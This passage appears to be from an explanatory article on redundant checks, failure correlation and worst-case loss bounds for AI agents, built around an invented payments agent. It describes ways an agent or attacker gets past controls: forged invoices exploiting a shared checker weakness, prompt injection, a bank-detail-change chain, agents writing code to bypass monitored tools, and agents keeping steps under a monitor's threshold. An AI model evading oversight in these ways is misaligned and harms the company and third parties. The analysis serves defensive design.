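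Asking the same model twice is a weak form of redundancy. The second run adds nothing if the model always gives the same answer. If its answers vary between runs, θ(x) becomes the fraction of runs that miss proposal x, and the hard cases are the proposals that this particular model tends to miss.

Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends the result from software to physical components whose chance of failure varies with their operating conditions. Checks on payments could have the same problem at the end of each month, if the clerk is rushed just when the supplier register is most out of date.

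### Checkers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that every team draws on the same range of possible programs, so an input that is hard for one team is equally hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, instead let the teams use deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ<sub>A</sub> or θ<sub>B</sub>, and the probability of a joint failure is

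P(both fail) = E[θ<sub>A</sub>] × E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the pair does better than an independent pair.

For example, suppose half the wrong proposals name the wrong payee and half state the wrong amount. Checker A misses 1.8% of the wrong payees and 0.2% of the wrong amounts, and checker B does the reverse. Each still misses 1% overall, but both miss only 0.0036% of wrong proposals. That allows about one wrong payment in 280 years, compared with one in 100 years for an independent pair.

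Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They defend the weaker conclusion that a pair built by different methods should fail together less often, on average, than an equally reliable pair built by one method, because which inputs are hard will always vary somewhat between methods.

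A checker with a different design still needs a low miss rate. If two similar checkers each miss 10% of the hard proposals, replacing one of them with a very different checker that misses 15% can make the pair worse.

When each checker can refuse a payment alone, in theory it is best to spread the available methods evenly among the checkers. With five checkers and three equally good methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. Littlewood and Miller found no similarly simple rule for systems in which two out of three checkers must agree, and mixing methods in those systems can increase the failure rate.

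Maintenance can make redundant checks less diverse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. An owner who retunes both checkers on the same list of past frauds may face this trade-off, because the frauds that still get past one checker are then more likely to get past the other.

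These theorems describe averages over all the programs that teams might write. A particular pair can be much better or worse, so the owner has to measure it. Among 10,000 planted wrong proposals, the two checkers should both miss about one if they are independent and about 11 if β is 0.1. If the second checker is a clerk, running the software first saves the clerk time, because only the 100 or so proposals it misses have to be mixed into the clerk's normal work. An independent clerk would miss about one of them.

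Showing that the rate is very low takes far more testing. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, the owner would have to test the pair on about 46,000 wrong proposals, without a joint miss, to be 99% confident that it misses fewer than one in 10,000. Engineers completed a test of that size on the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. An owner could run that many tests on two programs, but could hardly ask a clerk to review that many proposals.

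### Repetition and long tasks

Even an accurate failure rate for one action can mislead an owner whose agent repeats it. If an action causes harm with probability p, the chance that n independent repetitions cause harm at least once is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

A one-in-100,000 chance of harm may be tolerable for a single payment. But if an agent makes 100,000 payments a year, the chance of at least one harmful payment that year is 63%. To keep the yearly chance to 1%, the owner would need to reduce the chance of harm per payment to about one in ten million.

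The formula assumes that errors on different payments are independent, but a systematic defect causes the same error whenever the same input recurs. If a supplier bills weekly and both checkers misread its invoice layout, the company can make the same wrong payment every week. If companies average 0.11 wrong payments a year, most could then go centuries without one while an unlucky company makes dozens in a single year.

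A failure rate also applies only to a particular mix of work. Littlewood and colleagues warn that engineers cannot use tests from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another. If the company takes on many foreign suppliers, hard cases might rise from 10% to 20% of wrong proposals. Twice as many wrong payments would then pass both checkers, although neither checker had changed.

Small failure rates compound over long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, all 20 succeed with probability 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%. That leaves an 18% chance of at least one failure. For 100 steps, the chance is 63%. To reduce it to 1% for 20 steps, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

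Correlation between failures makes redundant checks less reliable, but it makes a task with many steps more likely to finish without a failure. If steps tend to fail together, the failures fall on fewer tasks, though each of those tasks has more of them. With a 1% failure rate for each step, the chance of at least one failure in 20 steps can be anywhere from 1% to 20%, depending on how much the failures overlap.

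The 18% includes harmless failures and omits harmful chains in which every step works as intended. More reliable steps would not prevent those chains. To catch them, a gate would have to examine the steps together.

### An attacker who keeps trying

The agent takes ten years to make 1,000 wrong proposals by accident, but an attacker might send 1,000 forged invoices in a week. If the attempts are independent and each is as easy to catch as an ordinary error, the chance that at least one passes both checkers is about 10% for the independent pair and about 66% for the pair with β = 0.1.

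Those figures are probably too optimistic, because Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution. An attacker who learns which proposals are hard can send only those. If each checker misses 10% of hard proposals, and misses them independently, each attempt has a 1% chance of passing both. The attacker then has an even chance of success after about 69 attempts and is almost certain to succeed within 1,000.

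A shared weakness can make the average miss rate useless as a guide to safety. Suppose both checkers approve any invoice that contains a particular odd sentence. No supplier would write the sentence by accident and random tests never include it, so it doesn't affect either checker's measured miss rate. An attacker who finds it can get every forged invoice through. Another pair of checkers might have identical test results and no such weakness. Safety against an attacker depends on the worst input the attacker can find and how much searching it takes to find it.

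Limiting attempts makes the search harder. If the company allows a sender only five attempts, the chance that one gets past the pair with β = 0.1 falls from 66% to about 0.5%. If it locks the sender out after the first refusal, the attacker must succeed on the first attempt. The chance of that is about 0.1%, or 1% if the attacker already knows which proposals are hard.

The limit has to count something that the attacker cannot easily multiply. A cap per email address is weak because addresses cost almost nothing, while a daily cap on payments to new bank accounts is harder to evade. Neither cap limits rehearsal, because an attacker who can rent the model that the company uses as a checker can try thousands of wordings in private and send only the one that works.

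A limit on attempts does not help once the attacker knows a reliable weakness, because the first attempt succeeds. The loss then depends on how much money the agent can move before someone stops it. Locks can also cause harm, since anyone could freeze a genuine supplier's payments by sending bad invoices in its name. Someone at the company therefore needs a way to contact the real supplier and release the lock.

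### When two controls count as independent

The NRC treats components as likely to fail from the same cause if they are similar in such respects as mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. For AI controls, Srivastava asks for evidence of separate code, data, vendors and causes of failure. An owner could ask the following questions about any two controls on an agent:

- Do both read material that an attacker can write?
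- Do both depend on the same data, model, supplier or credentials?
- Can one person or one software update change both?
- Can the agent, or either control, alter the other control?
- Are the same cases hard for both?

Two controls can have no parts in common and still fail on the same cases, so the last question needs a joint test.

A second model is usually the hardest control to justify treating as independent. Using a different supplier removes some shared causes of failure, but the same misleading invoice can still cause both models to fail. The owner can reduce that risk by giving the second model only the purchase order, the amount and the account number, so that it never receives text hidden in the invoice. Unless the two models have been tested together, the owner should assume that the pair is no better than the better model alone.

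**A fixed rule** has a stronger claim, for a reason that Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, set out. At Sizewell B, the computer-based protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it is free of faults. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor, and its design might be perfect. Both can fail on the same demand only if the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect, so the probability of a joint failure is at most

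P(complex system fails on the demand) × P(simple system is imperfect)

Multiplying is valid here because whether the simple system has a design fault does not depend on which demand arrives. Suppose that a model misses 1% of payments to unregistered accounts, and the owner is 99% sure that the register check has no fault that would let one through. The chance that such a payment gets past both is then at most one in 10,000, the same as for two independent checkers that each miss 1%. But the risk grows much less over many attempts than it would with independent checkers. If the register check has no fault, every attempt fails, so the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 1%.

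This argument covers only what the rule checks, so it does not extend to inflated invoices. It also assumes the register is correct. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident that resulted from a poor algorithm for processing sensor data, which had no diverse backup. A payments register can be a single point of failure in the same way. They add that an assessor's confidence in the two systems may be linked, for example if one misunderstanding of what the systems must do affects both estimates.

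A human reviewer shares few components with software but may have trouble with the same cases, such as a near-perfect forgery. Littlewood and colleagues make a similar point about aircraft instruments that measure speed by different physical principles. The difference helps against physical faults but does not guarantee that the designers avoided related mistakes. A reviewer who sees the model's recommendation first may also just follow it.

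Srivastava would therefore measure how often reviewers approve recommendations that the testers know to be wrong. The test should also count how often they reject correct ones, because a reviewer who blocks everything is not an effective control. A reviewer who spends very little time on each review and approves nearly everything is probably not really checking. A clerk's check is more likely to be independent when it uses information that came from neither the agent nor the model, such as what the supplier says over the phone.

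A physical limit, such as the balance of an account with no overdraft, does not depend on anyone's judgment of the invoice, so a misleading invoice cannot bypass it. It is independent of the checkers as long as neither they nor the agent can add money to the account. But it limits only the total loss. A $50,000 balance does not stop a wrong payment of $9,000, so it cannot count as a second control on that payment.

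After a failure, owners also need to reconsider whether their checks are independent. When the NRC assesses a deficiency that could have affected all the redundant components in a system, it adjusts the probability of common-cause failure. This adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the deficiency's risk. Similarly, if a new kind of forged invoice gets past one of a payments agent's two checkers, the owner should assume it will get past the other until a test shows otherwise.

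## How a worst-case bound is calculated for an agent, and how it can fail

An owner who cannot show that two checkers fail independently can assume instead that both have failed, and calculate how much harm the agent could then do. The calculation has four steps:

1. Assume that the agent does the most harmful things its permissions allow, and that every check relying on judgment approves them.
2. List the routes by which those actions could cause harm.
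3. For each route, find the largest loss before someone detects the problem and stops the agent.
4. Add up the routes that the agent could take at the same time, and compare the total with a limit set in advance.

The first step assumes the most expensive failure available because an attacker who steers the agent through prompt injection will look for it, even though few agents fail that way. The analysis is conservative, so money that a bank might return counts as lost.

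### Three days of wrong payments

Suppose the owner of the payments agent can tolerate a loss of $200,000, and the staff need three days to notice wrong payments and stop them.

| Limits in force | Calculation | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 per payment, 400 payments a day | 3 × 400 × $10,000 | $12 million |
| The same, plus a $50,000 daily total | 3 × $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Ten agents, each with its own $50,000 daily total | 10 × 3 × $50,000 | $1.5 million |

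The cap on each payment does little to reduce the worst-case loss because the agent can repeat the payment. The cap on the daily total reduces the loss 80-fold and brings it under the limit. Ten agents with separate daily caps exceed the limit again, although each would pass if the owner assessed it alone. One daily cap shared by all ten would bring the loss back to $150,000.

The worst-case bound can depend on when a daily spending cap resets. If it resets at midnight and the trouble starts at noon on Monday, a three-day period ends at noon on Thursday and spans four calendar days. The agent can then spend up to the cap four times, for a total of $200,000, which leaves no margin. Capping spending over any 24-hour period avoids this.

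Wrong payments are only one route, and the other routes may not pass through the payment cap at all.

| Route | What limits the loss |
|---|---|
| Paying the wrong account | The bank's daily total |
| Changing suppliers' account numbers | Nothing in the agent's caps, because staff may send their own payments to the false accounts |
| Deleting invoices | The age of the last good backup and the time needed to restore it |
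| Emailing suppliers' details to a stranger | The number of records the agent can read |

The second route could cost more than the first, and could keep costing money after someone has stopped the agent. The simplest remedy is to remove the agent's permission to change account numbers. Listing the routes is the least certain part of the method, because the calculation includes only the routes that someone thought of.

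### What creates the bound

**Narrow credentials** eliminate some of the ways an agent can cause a loss. EngX makes access the first control because access determines the worst plausible outcome. An agent that prepares payments for someone else to execute cannot lose money by itself, even if it prepares every payment wrongly.

**Total caps** limit the sum of many actions, and **rate limits** slow them down. A rate limit helps only if detection depends on elapsed time. If the staff notice a problem after three days, cutting the rate from 400 payments a day to 50 reduces the first figure in the table from $12 million to $1.5 million. But if a bulk error becomes visible only around the thousandth action, the company loses up to $10 million at either rate.

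**Delayed execution** gives people time to cancel. If the bank holds each payment for 24 hours, staff who discover the problem after three days can still cancel the last day's payments, which reduces the loss from $150,000 to $100,000. A three-day hold could reduce it to almost nothing, if cancellation works and the agent cannot shorten the hold. Honest suppliers would also wait three days for their money, but the owner could limit the hold to accounts the company has never paid before.

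**Tested backups** bound the harm from deletion and corruption. They have to go back further than the time it takes to detect the damage. If an agent corrupts the accounts for three days before anyone notices, and the company keeps only two nightly backups, both contain errors. The agent's credentials must not give it access to the backups, and someone must have practised restoring them, since an untested backup may be unreadable.

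**Isolation** keeps an agent's effects inside a sandbox or a test copy of the accounts. Each outside connection, such as email, the web or a shared folder, gives those effects a way out that the owner has to analyse separately.

The calculation should also include the time needed to stop the agent. EngX recommends a "safe mode" that pauses sending and updating but lets the agent keep summarizing and drafting. The owner decides beforehand who may trigger it and rehearses it like a fire drill. Rehearsing also lets the owner measure the stopping time instead of guessing it.

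### The bound needs a dependable control

If the bank's limit on the daily total is not working when the agent goes wrong, the loss can reach $12 million instead of $150,000. An owner who uses bounded-consequence analysis therefore still relies on controls, but can rely on a few simpler ones that count money instead of ones that judge invoices.

Suppose the owner expects a runaway agent once in ten years and will accept a loss above $200,000 once in 1,000 years. The cap may then fail in no more than one in 100 runaways. The register check has a stricter target because it faces 100 wrong proposals a year. The owner still has to show that the cap meets its target, for example by regularly attempting a payment over the limit and confirming that the bank refuses it.

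A cap can fail because someone raises it for a busy week and forgets to lower it, or because the agent gains access to a second account. A shared cap can also fail if several agents spend the same remaining budget at once. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes a commercial system with a similar problem. Its shared records can take time to become consistent, so it may miss violations when many agents are busy. A cap on money needs a stricter method, in which each agent reserves its amount before paying and the system accepts reservations one at a time.

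The same paper calls the central program that checks actions a single point of failure. If it stops responding, the owner must either block every agent or let them all run unchecked. Only blocking preserves the bound, so the paper recommends treating a missing answer as a refusal. It also recommends keeping backup copies of the program.

### An irreversibility budget

Money is easy to add up, but deletions, messages and changes to settings have no common unit. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes one for military agents. Each tool call a receives an irreversibility score ι(a) between 0 and 1. A read-only database query scores 0, and sending an authorization to release a weapon scores 1. The running total after t calls is

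I(t) = ι(a<sub>1</sub>) + ι(a<sub>2</sub>) + … + ι(a<sub>t</sub>)

When the total reaches a budget set by the commander, the agent must pause until a person authorizes it to continue. The agent must also show its planned calls and how much of the budget they would use, so the commander can intervene earlier.

Sahoo adds a collective budget for groups. In a hypothetical mission, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5.0 each, or 40 in total, but the group may use only 25. This limit prevents many small allowances from adding up to a large irreversible effect, as they did for the ten payment agents.

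The proposal has at least two gaps. A budget of 5.0 allows a drone to send five weapon authorizations before it must pause, because no single action can score more than 1. The most serious actions therefore need their own approval rule, regardless of how much of the budget remains. The drone also pauses only after its total reaches the limit, so a drone at 4.9 can take an action that scores 1 and finish at 5.9. Checking the projected total before each action would prevent this.

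Renewals also weaken the limit. If a tired supervisor renews a budget of 5.0 five times in a shift, the real limit for that shift is 30. The limit also depends on people assigning accurate scores. Sahoo acknowledges that the framework's measurements still need calibration, and that an adversary could manipulate them to make agents stop working. Nobody has tested the budget in operation.

An owner can still use the idea for effects that have no price. The payments company could assign a score to each deleted record and each outside email, keep the running total in a program the agent cannot alter, and continue to cap payments in dollars.

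### When each step is allowed and the sequence is not

A running total scores each action separately, so it misses harm that comes from a combination of actions. Reading a confidential file scores 0 on Sahoo's scale, so the total after the agent sends an email is the same whether or not it read the file first. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that permission must depend on the whole sequence of steps so far, which it calls the path.

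In the formal model, a rule takes the agent's identity, its path (the steps it has taken so far), the proposed next step and a shared record of what all the organization's agents have done. It returns the probability that the step would break the rule. Ordinary access control usually checks only the agent's identity and the type of action, so an agent that may read the database and send email has all the permissions it needs to leak the database.

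In the payments example, a change of bank details followed by a genuine invoice can pass every gate:

| Step | Action | Why the step passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On Monday, the agent reads an email, apparently from a supplier, that gives a new account number | Reading changes nothing |
| 2 | The agent updates the supplier's record | The agent may maintain supplier records |
| 3 | On Tuesday, the agent proposes to pay the supplier's genuine invoice for $9,500 | The account matches the register, the invoice matches the purchase order, and the amount is under both caps |

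The money goes to the attacker. A rule on sequences could block payments to any account number an agent has changed until a person phones the supplier to confirm the new number. The rule would block the payment in the third step, but would allow the same payment if the agent had not changed the account number in the second.

To apply the rule, the gate needs only one mark on each supplier's record, showing whether anyone has confirmed the current number. It does not have to reread the agent's whole history. The mark has to remain after Monday's task ends, or the gate will treat Tuesday's payment as the start of a clean path. It also has to be visible when one agent changes the number and another pays, which is why the model includes a shared record.

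Sequence rules need careful wording. One example rule in the paper blocks an outside action by a high-risk agent unless a human approval already appears in the path. Taken literally, this rule would allow every later email in a task once a human had approved one harmless email. Each approval should cover one specified action and then expire.

The paper combines its rules by calculating the probability that a step breaks at least one of them:

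v = 1 − (1 − π<sub>1</sub>)(1 − π<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − π<sub>n</sub>)

Here π<sub>1</sub> is the first rule's output, and so on. If ten rules each give 5%, the combined figure is 40%, which might block a step that no single rule would block. The formula treats the violations as independent. In practice the same fact may trigger all ten rules, and then 40% is too high.

An organization also sets a risk budget, B, for the expected number of tasks that end in a violation. Unlike a cap on payments, B limits an average, so a single ruinous violation can still occur. The outputs would have to be accurate probabilities, but the paper states that in the system it describes they are only seriousness scores. The paper reports no experiments, and two of its authors work for the company that makes the system.

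Rules on sequences stop only the chains that someone has anticipated. The limit on the daily total still caps the loss from other chains of payments, so the owner has reason to use both. The paper's rules also assume that the agent is not planning around them. The paper describes this assumption as reasonable for the agents of March 2026 but fragile, since an agent that could see its own scores might learn to keep each step below the threshold.

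### Quantilizers: limiting how far an agent departs from ordinary behaviour

Theorists have tried to bound harm without listing every way it could happen. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as an alternative to an agent that always picks the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people would normally take and how often they take them. It ranks those actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

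The bound follows from one fact. Discarding the lower 90% of the distribution makes each remaining action at most ten times as likely as before. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so if costs are never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

Suppose one in 10,000 of the ways clerks handle an invoice has a hidden cost of $50,000, and the others have none. A clerk's hidden cost averages $5 per invoice. A 0.1-quantilizer's averages at most $50, and a 0.01-quantilizer's at most $500. These limits hold even if the owner doesn't know which way is costly. If the costly way happens to score highest, an agent that always maximizes the score will choose it every time and lose $50,000 per invoice.

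This bound limits an average, so a quantilizer can still lose $50,000 on a single invoice. It is also much weaker for repeated decisions, as MIRI acknowledges. For example, a fraud might take three unusual steps, each of which a clerk takes independently once in 100 times. Clerks would then complete the sequence once in a million times. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each step separately can make every step ten times as likely, and the whole sequence 1,000 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but it assumes that costs are independent, which may well be false for a harmful chain of actions.

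*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that the guarantee's assumption about costs must include a limit on how much better an action can be than its score suggests. Without that limit, a few actions with large hidden benefits could offset others with large hidden harms, making the base distribution look harmless on average. A quantilizer might then select the harmful actions and leave out the beneficial ones. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers this unlimited case the right model for a fully general autonomous task, because ordinary actions can have large and distant effects.

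Carey also compared quantilizers with other methods on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game. In all three, an agent trained only to maximize the given score exploited it and did badly at the real task. The quantilizers did better than that agent. One quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation on one control task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other and on pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. These tests used small networks and games, so they are weak evidence of how a language-model agent would handle payments.

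An owner would probably have to get the base distribution by training a model to imitate the clerks. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) later showed that an agent can stay close to such a model without staying close to the clerks. In unfamiliar situations, a cautious imitator has to give some probability to actions the clerks would never take, and the agent can choose those actions without departing far from the imitator.

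*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a related bound for systems that an automatic evaluator scores. Let d measure how far the new behaviour departs from the old, using a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the evaluator's error always lies within a range of width M, its average error can change by at most

M × √(d/2)

For a range of $1,000 and a departure of 0.02, the change is at most $100. The bound depends on M, so it is no use to an owner if an attacker can create errors of any size. It also requires measuring the agent's behaviour. Limiting the number of edits to its instructions would not be enough, since changing one word can alter everything the agent does.

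### Cautious estimates of the probability of harm

A gate could instead estimate how likely each action is to cause harm and refuse the risky ones. This is difficult because the true account of the situation is unknown. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to make the estimate err towards caution.

Their system considers many theories of how the world works and gives each a probability based on the data so far. For each theory, it multiplies that probability by the chance of harm the theory predicts. It selects the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's prediction of harm. An invented example for one invoice shows the effect:

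| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice is genuine | 70% | 0.1% | 0.0007 |
| The supplier has made a mistake | 25% | 10% | 0.025 |
| The invoice is a forgery | 5% | 90% | 0.045 |

The average chance of harm is about 7%, so a gate that refuses anything above 10% would approve the payment. The cautious method selects the forgery theory, estimates the chance of harm at 90%, and refuses.

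With enough independent data from an unchanging source, the true theory becomes the most probable one. The selected theory's probability multiplied by its predicted chance of harm is at least as large as the same product for the true theory. Since the selected theory is no more probable than the true one, it must predict at least as great a chance of harm, so its prediction is an upper bound on the real chance.

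The conditions for the bound are demanding, because the true theory must be among those the system considers and must start with a probability above zero. The basic theorem shows that some amount of data is enough, but not how much, and practical versions of the bound hold only with some probability. Bengio and colleagues also study data that are not independent, which matters because an attacker chooses what the gate sees. If a skilful forgery lowers the probability of the forgery theory from 5% to 0.1%, the product of that probability and the theory's 90% chance of harm falls to 0.0009. The method would then select the theory of an innocent mistake and put the chance of harm at 10%, when it is actually 90%.

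In a later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address a different danger, that the model making the predictions might itself become an agent with goals and understate harm on purpose. They propose training a predictor without ever rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted odds of harm from releasing it are too far above the odds of harm from giving no answer. They prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because such a predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions.

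The proof does not cover people misusing an honest predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also judges safety by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, and that reasoner could be wrong about the world. One essential part, the process that separates facts from people's claims, exists only as a list of requirements. For now, an owner could use a cautious estimate as an additional gate, but not as a hard limit in a worst-case calculation.

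### Harms that a cap does not contain

The damage from **disclosed secrets** has no natural maximum. A limit of 400 records a day would restrict the payments agent to 1,200 records in three days, but it would not cap the damage, because one leaked password can matter more than a thousand addresses. Restricting what the agent can read gives a more dependable bound, so the agent should not have access to secrets it does not need.

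**Harm to third parties** can be missing from the calculation. The $150,000 includes the company's loss but not the harm to a small supplier that fails because its payment went elsewhere, or to a person whose bank details reach a criminal. An owner may accept a loss to the company but has much less right to accept one for strangers, so their losses need to be calculated separately and held to a lower limit. The cap can also harm third parties, because once wrong payments use up the daily total, genuine suppliers don't get paid until the next day.

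**Acquired credentials** undermine the first step of the method, in which the owner lists what the agent may do. The agent may find a password in an email or a key in a file and then do more than the list covers. An agent that can run code may also write its own program to send email, bypassing the tool that the gate monitors. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* treats this as an open problem and recommends restricting or confining code execution. A conservative owner would count every credential the agent could read as one it already holds.

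**Delegation to other agents** makes it unclear how many agents the calculation covers. If an agent can create helpers and each receives a new $50,000 total, the loss has no upper limit, so helpers should spend from the budget of the agent that created them. Agents also have to pass on their history. If a helper reads confidential data and returns a summary, the first agent now holds that data without having opened the file. The paper suggests passing back at least the highest sensitivity level the helper encountered, but leaves open how an organization should count a helper's violations.

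### Does worst-case analysis forbid useful work?

A common objection to worst-case analysis is that nearly every useful agent could do something terrible in principle, so an owner who assumes the worst will never switch one on. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* makes a similar point, that a system which blocks every task has no violations but does no work. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) reports evidence of this trade-off from tests of a method that gives an agent a budget of estimated risk for a multi-step task. With all four language models tested, a looser budget made the agent more useful but less safe.

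The payments example has the same problem. If the company makes its 100,000 payments over 250 working days, it makes 400 a day, and a daily limit of $50,000 allows an average of $125 each. A company whose typical invoice is $2,000 would need a daily limit of $800,000. If detection took three days, its bound would be $2.4 million.

The owner need not apply one bound to all the work. Suppose nine in ten of the 400 daily invoices are small and average $100. The agent can pay those 360 for $36,000 a day, which fits under the cap, and the worst case stays at $150,000. The agent can still prepare the other 40 payments, but the bank releases the money only after a person approves them, and that person phones the supplier when an account is new. The company justifies the small payments by bounding the loss, and the large ones by independent controls.

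An owner can also reduce the bound by detecting errors sooner, without refusing any work. If staff compare payments with purchase orders every evening and can stop the agent that night, the exposure falls from three days to one. The owner could then allow three times the daily total for the same tolerable loss. Before enforcing a new limit, the owner can run it for a few weeks, only recording what it would have blocked, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* recommends for new rules.

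Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, offer a theoretical version of this reply for very capable systems. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent pursuing a fixed goal defined by outcomes tends towards catastrophe once it is capable enough, because no designer can specify the goal in enough detail. In their model, constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The theorem does not specify how much constraint is right for a payments agent.

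The objection is strongest when a harmful action is the same size as a useful one. An agent that negotiates a merger has to send confidential documents to outsiders, and a single email to the wrong address could cause all the harm the owner fears. A cap can't block that email while allowing the useful ones, so the owner has to rely on independent checks of the recipient and the contents, or have a person send the documents.

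## Experiments on redundant checks and approval gates

Experiments can measure how often redundant checks fail on the same cases. Engineers ran the best-known experiment in the 1980s, using programs written by students. Researchers have recently investigated the same question with language models, and a few have observed people approving or rejecting an agent's actions.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

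Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested N-version programming. In this technique, several teams write separate programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the answer most of them give. If the programs fail independently, the system can be far more reliable than any one of them.

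Students at two US universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

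Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 cases of shared failure, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Some of the shared mistakes came from hard parts of the problem, as the theory of coincident failure would predict. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Each of the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed affected programs from both universities, so keeping the teams 3,000 miles apart had not prevented them.

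The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a proponent of the technique, and several of his former students objected that the programmers had worked casually and tested too little, and pointed to a UCLA experiment in which identical faults were rare. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They added that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because two programs with different faults can still fail on the same input.

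Knight and Leveson's best evidence came from a later experiment led by NASA, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs and a development method close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, failures were not independent in that experiment either. They were defending their own work, but one of their critics had helped run the NASA experiment.

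Neither experiment showed that redundancy was useless. The reply lists average failure rates for single programs and for groups of three that vote:

| Experiment | One program | Three programs voting | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | About 18-fold |
| NASA | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 30-fold |

If Knight and Leveson's programs had failed independently, voting groups of three would have failed about once in a million cases, more than 600 times less often than a single program. Voting did help a great deal, but the groups failed more than 30 times as often as they would have if failures were independent.

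Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability that life-critical systems need. To show with 95% confidence that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine.

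### Programs written by AI agents

Coding agents have made it practical to produce the separate versions needed to repeat the 1986 experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random cases.

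Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the programming language or the agent system often made no difference. Among pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

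Ron and colleagues then tried every group of three programs. Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. These averages overstate how well voting handled shared mistakes, because more than half of the single-program average comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two sound partners can easily outvote it. At the 95th percentile, where most failures came from mistakes that several programs shared, voting reduced the count only from 429 to 419.

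The 1986 problem is a single specification, and its solutions may be in the models' training data. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used a wider sample of 224 programming-contest problems, with 12 models, five languages and three ways of wording the prompt. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, voting gave less than 30% of the gain expected from independent failures.

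The choice of model mattered much more than the language or the prompt. If an owner asks one coding agent to write the register check in both Python and Rust, the second copy will therefore probably add little protection. Using a different model helps more, but both models may still misread the same unclear sentence in the specification. Clarifying that sentence would help both programs.

These studies measured errors on ordinary or randomly chosen inputs, with no attacker choosing them. They did not measure how often two programs would both allow a rare, ruinous action.

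### When one model checks another

A second model can review an action directly instead of writing a program to check it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions:

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
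|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

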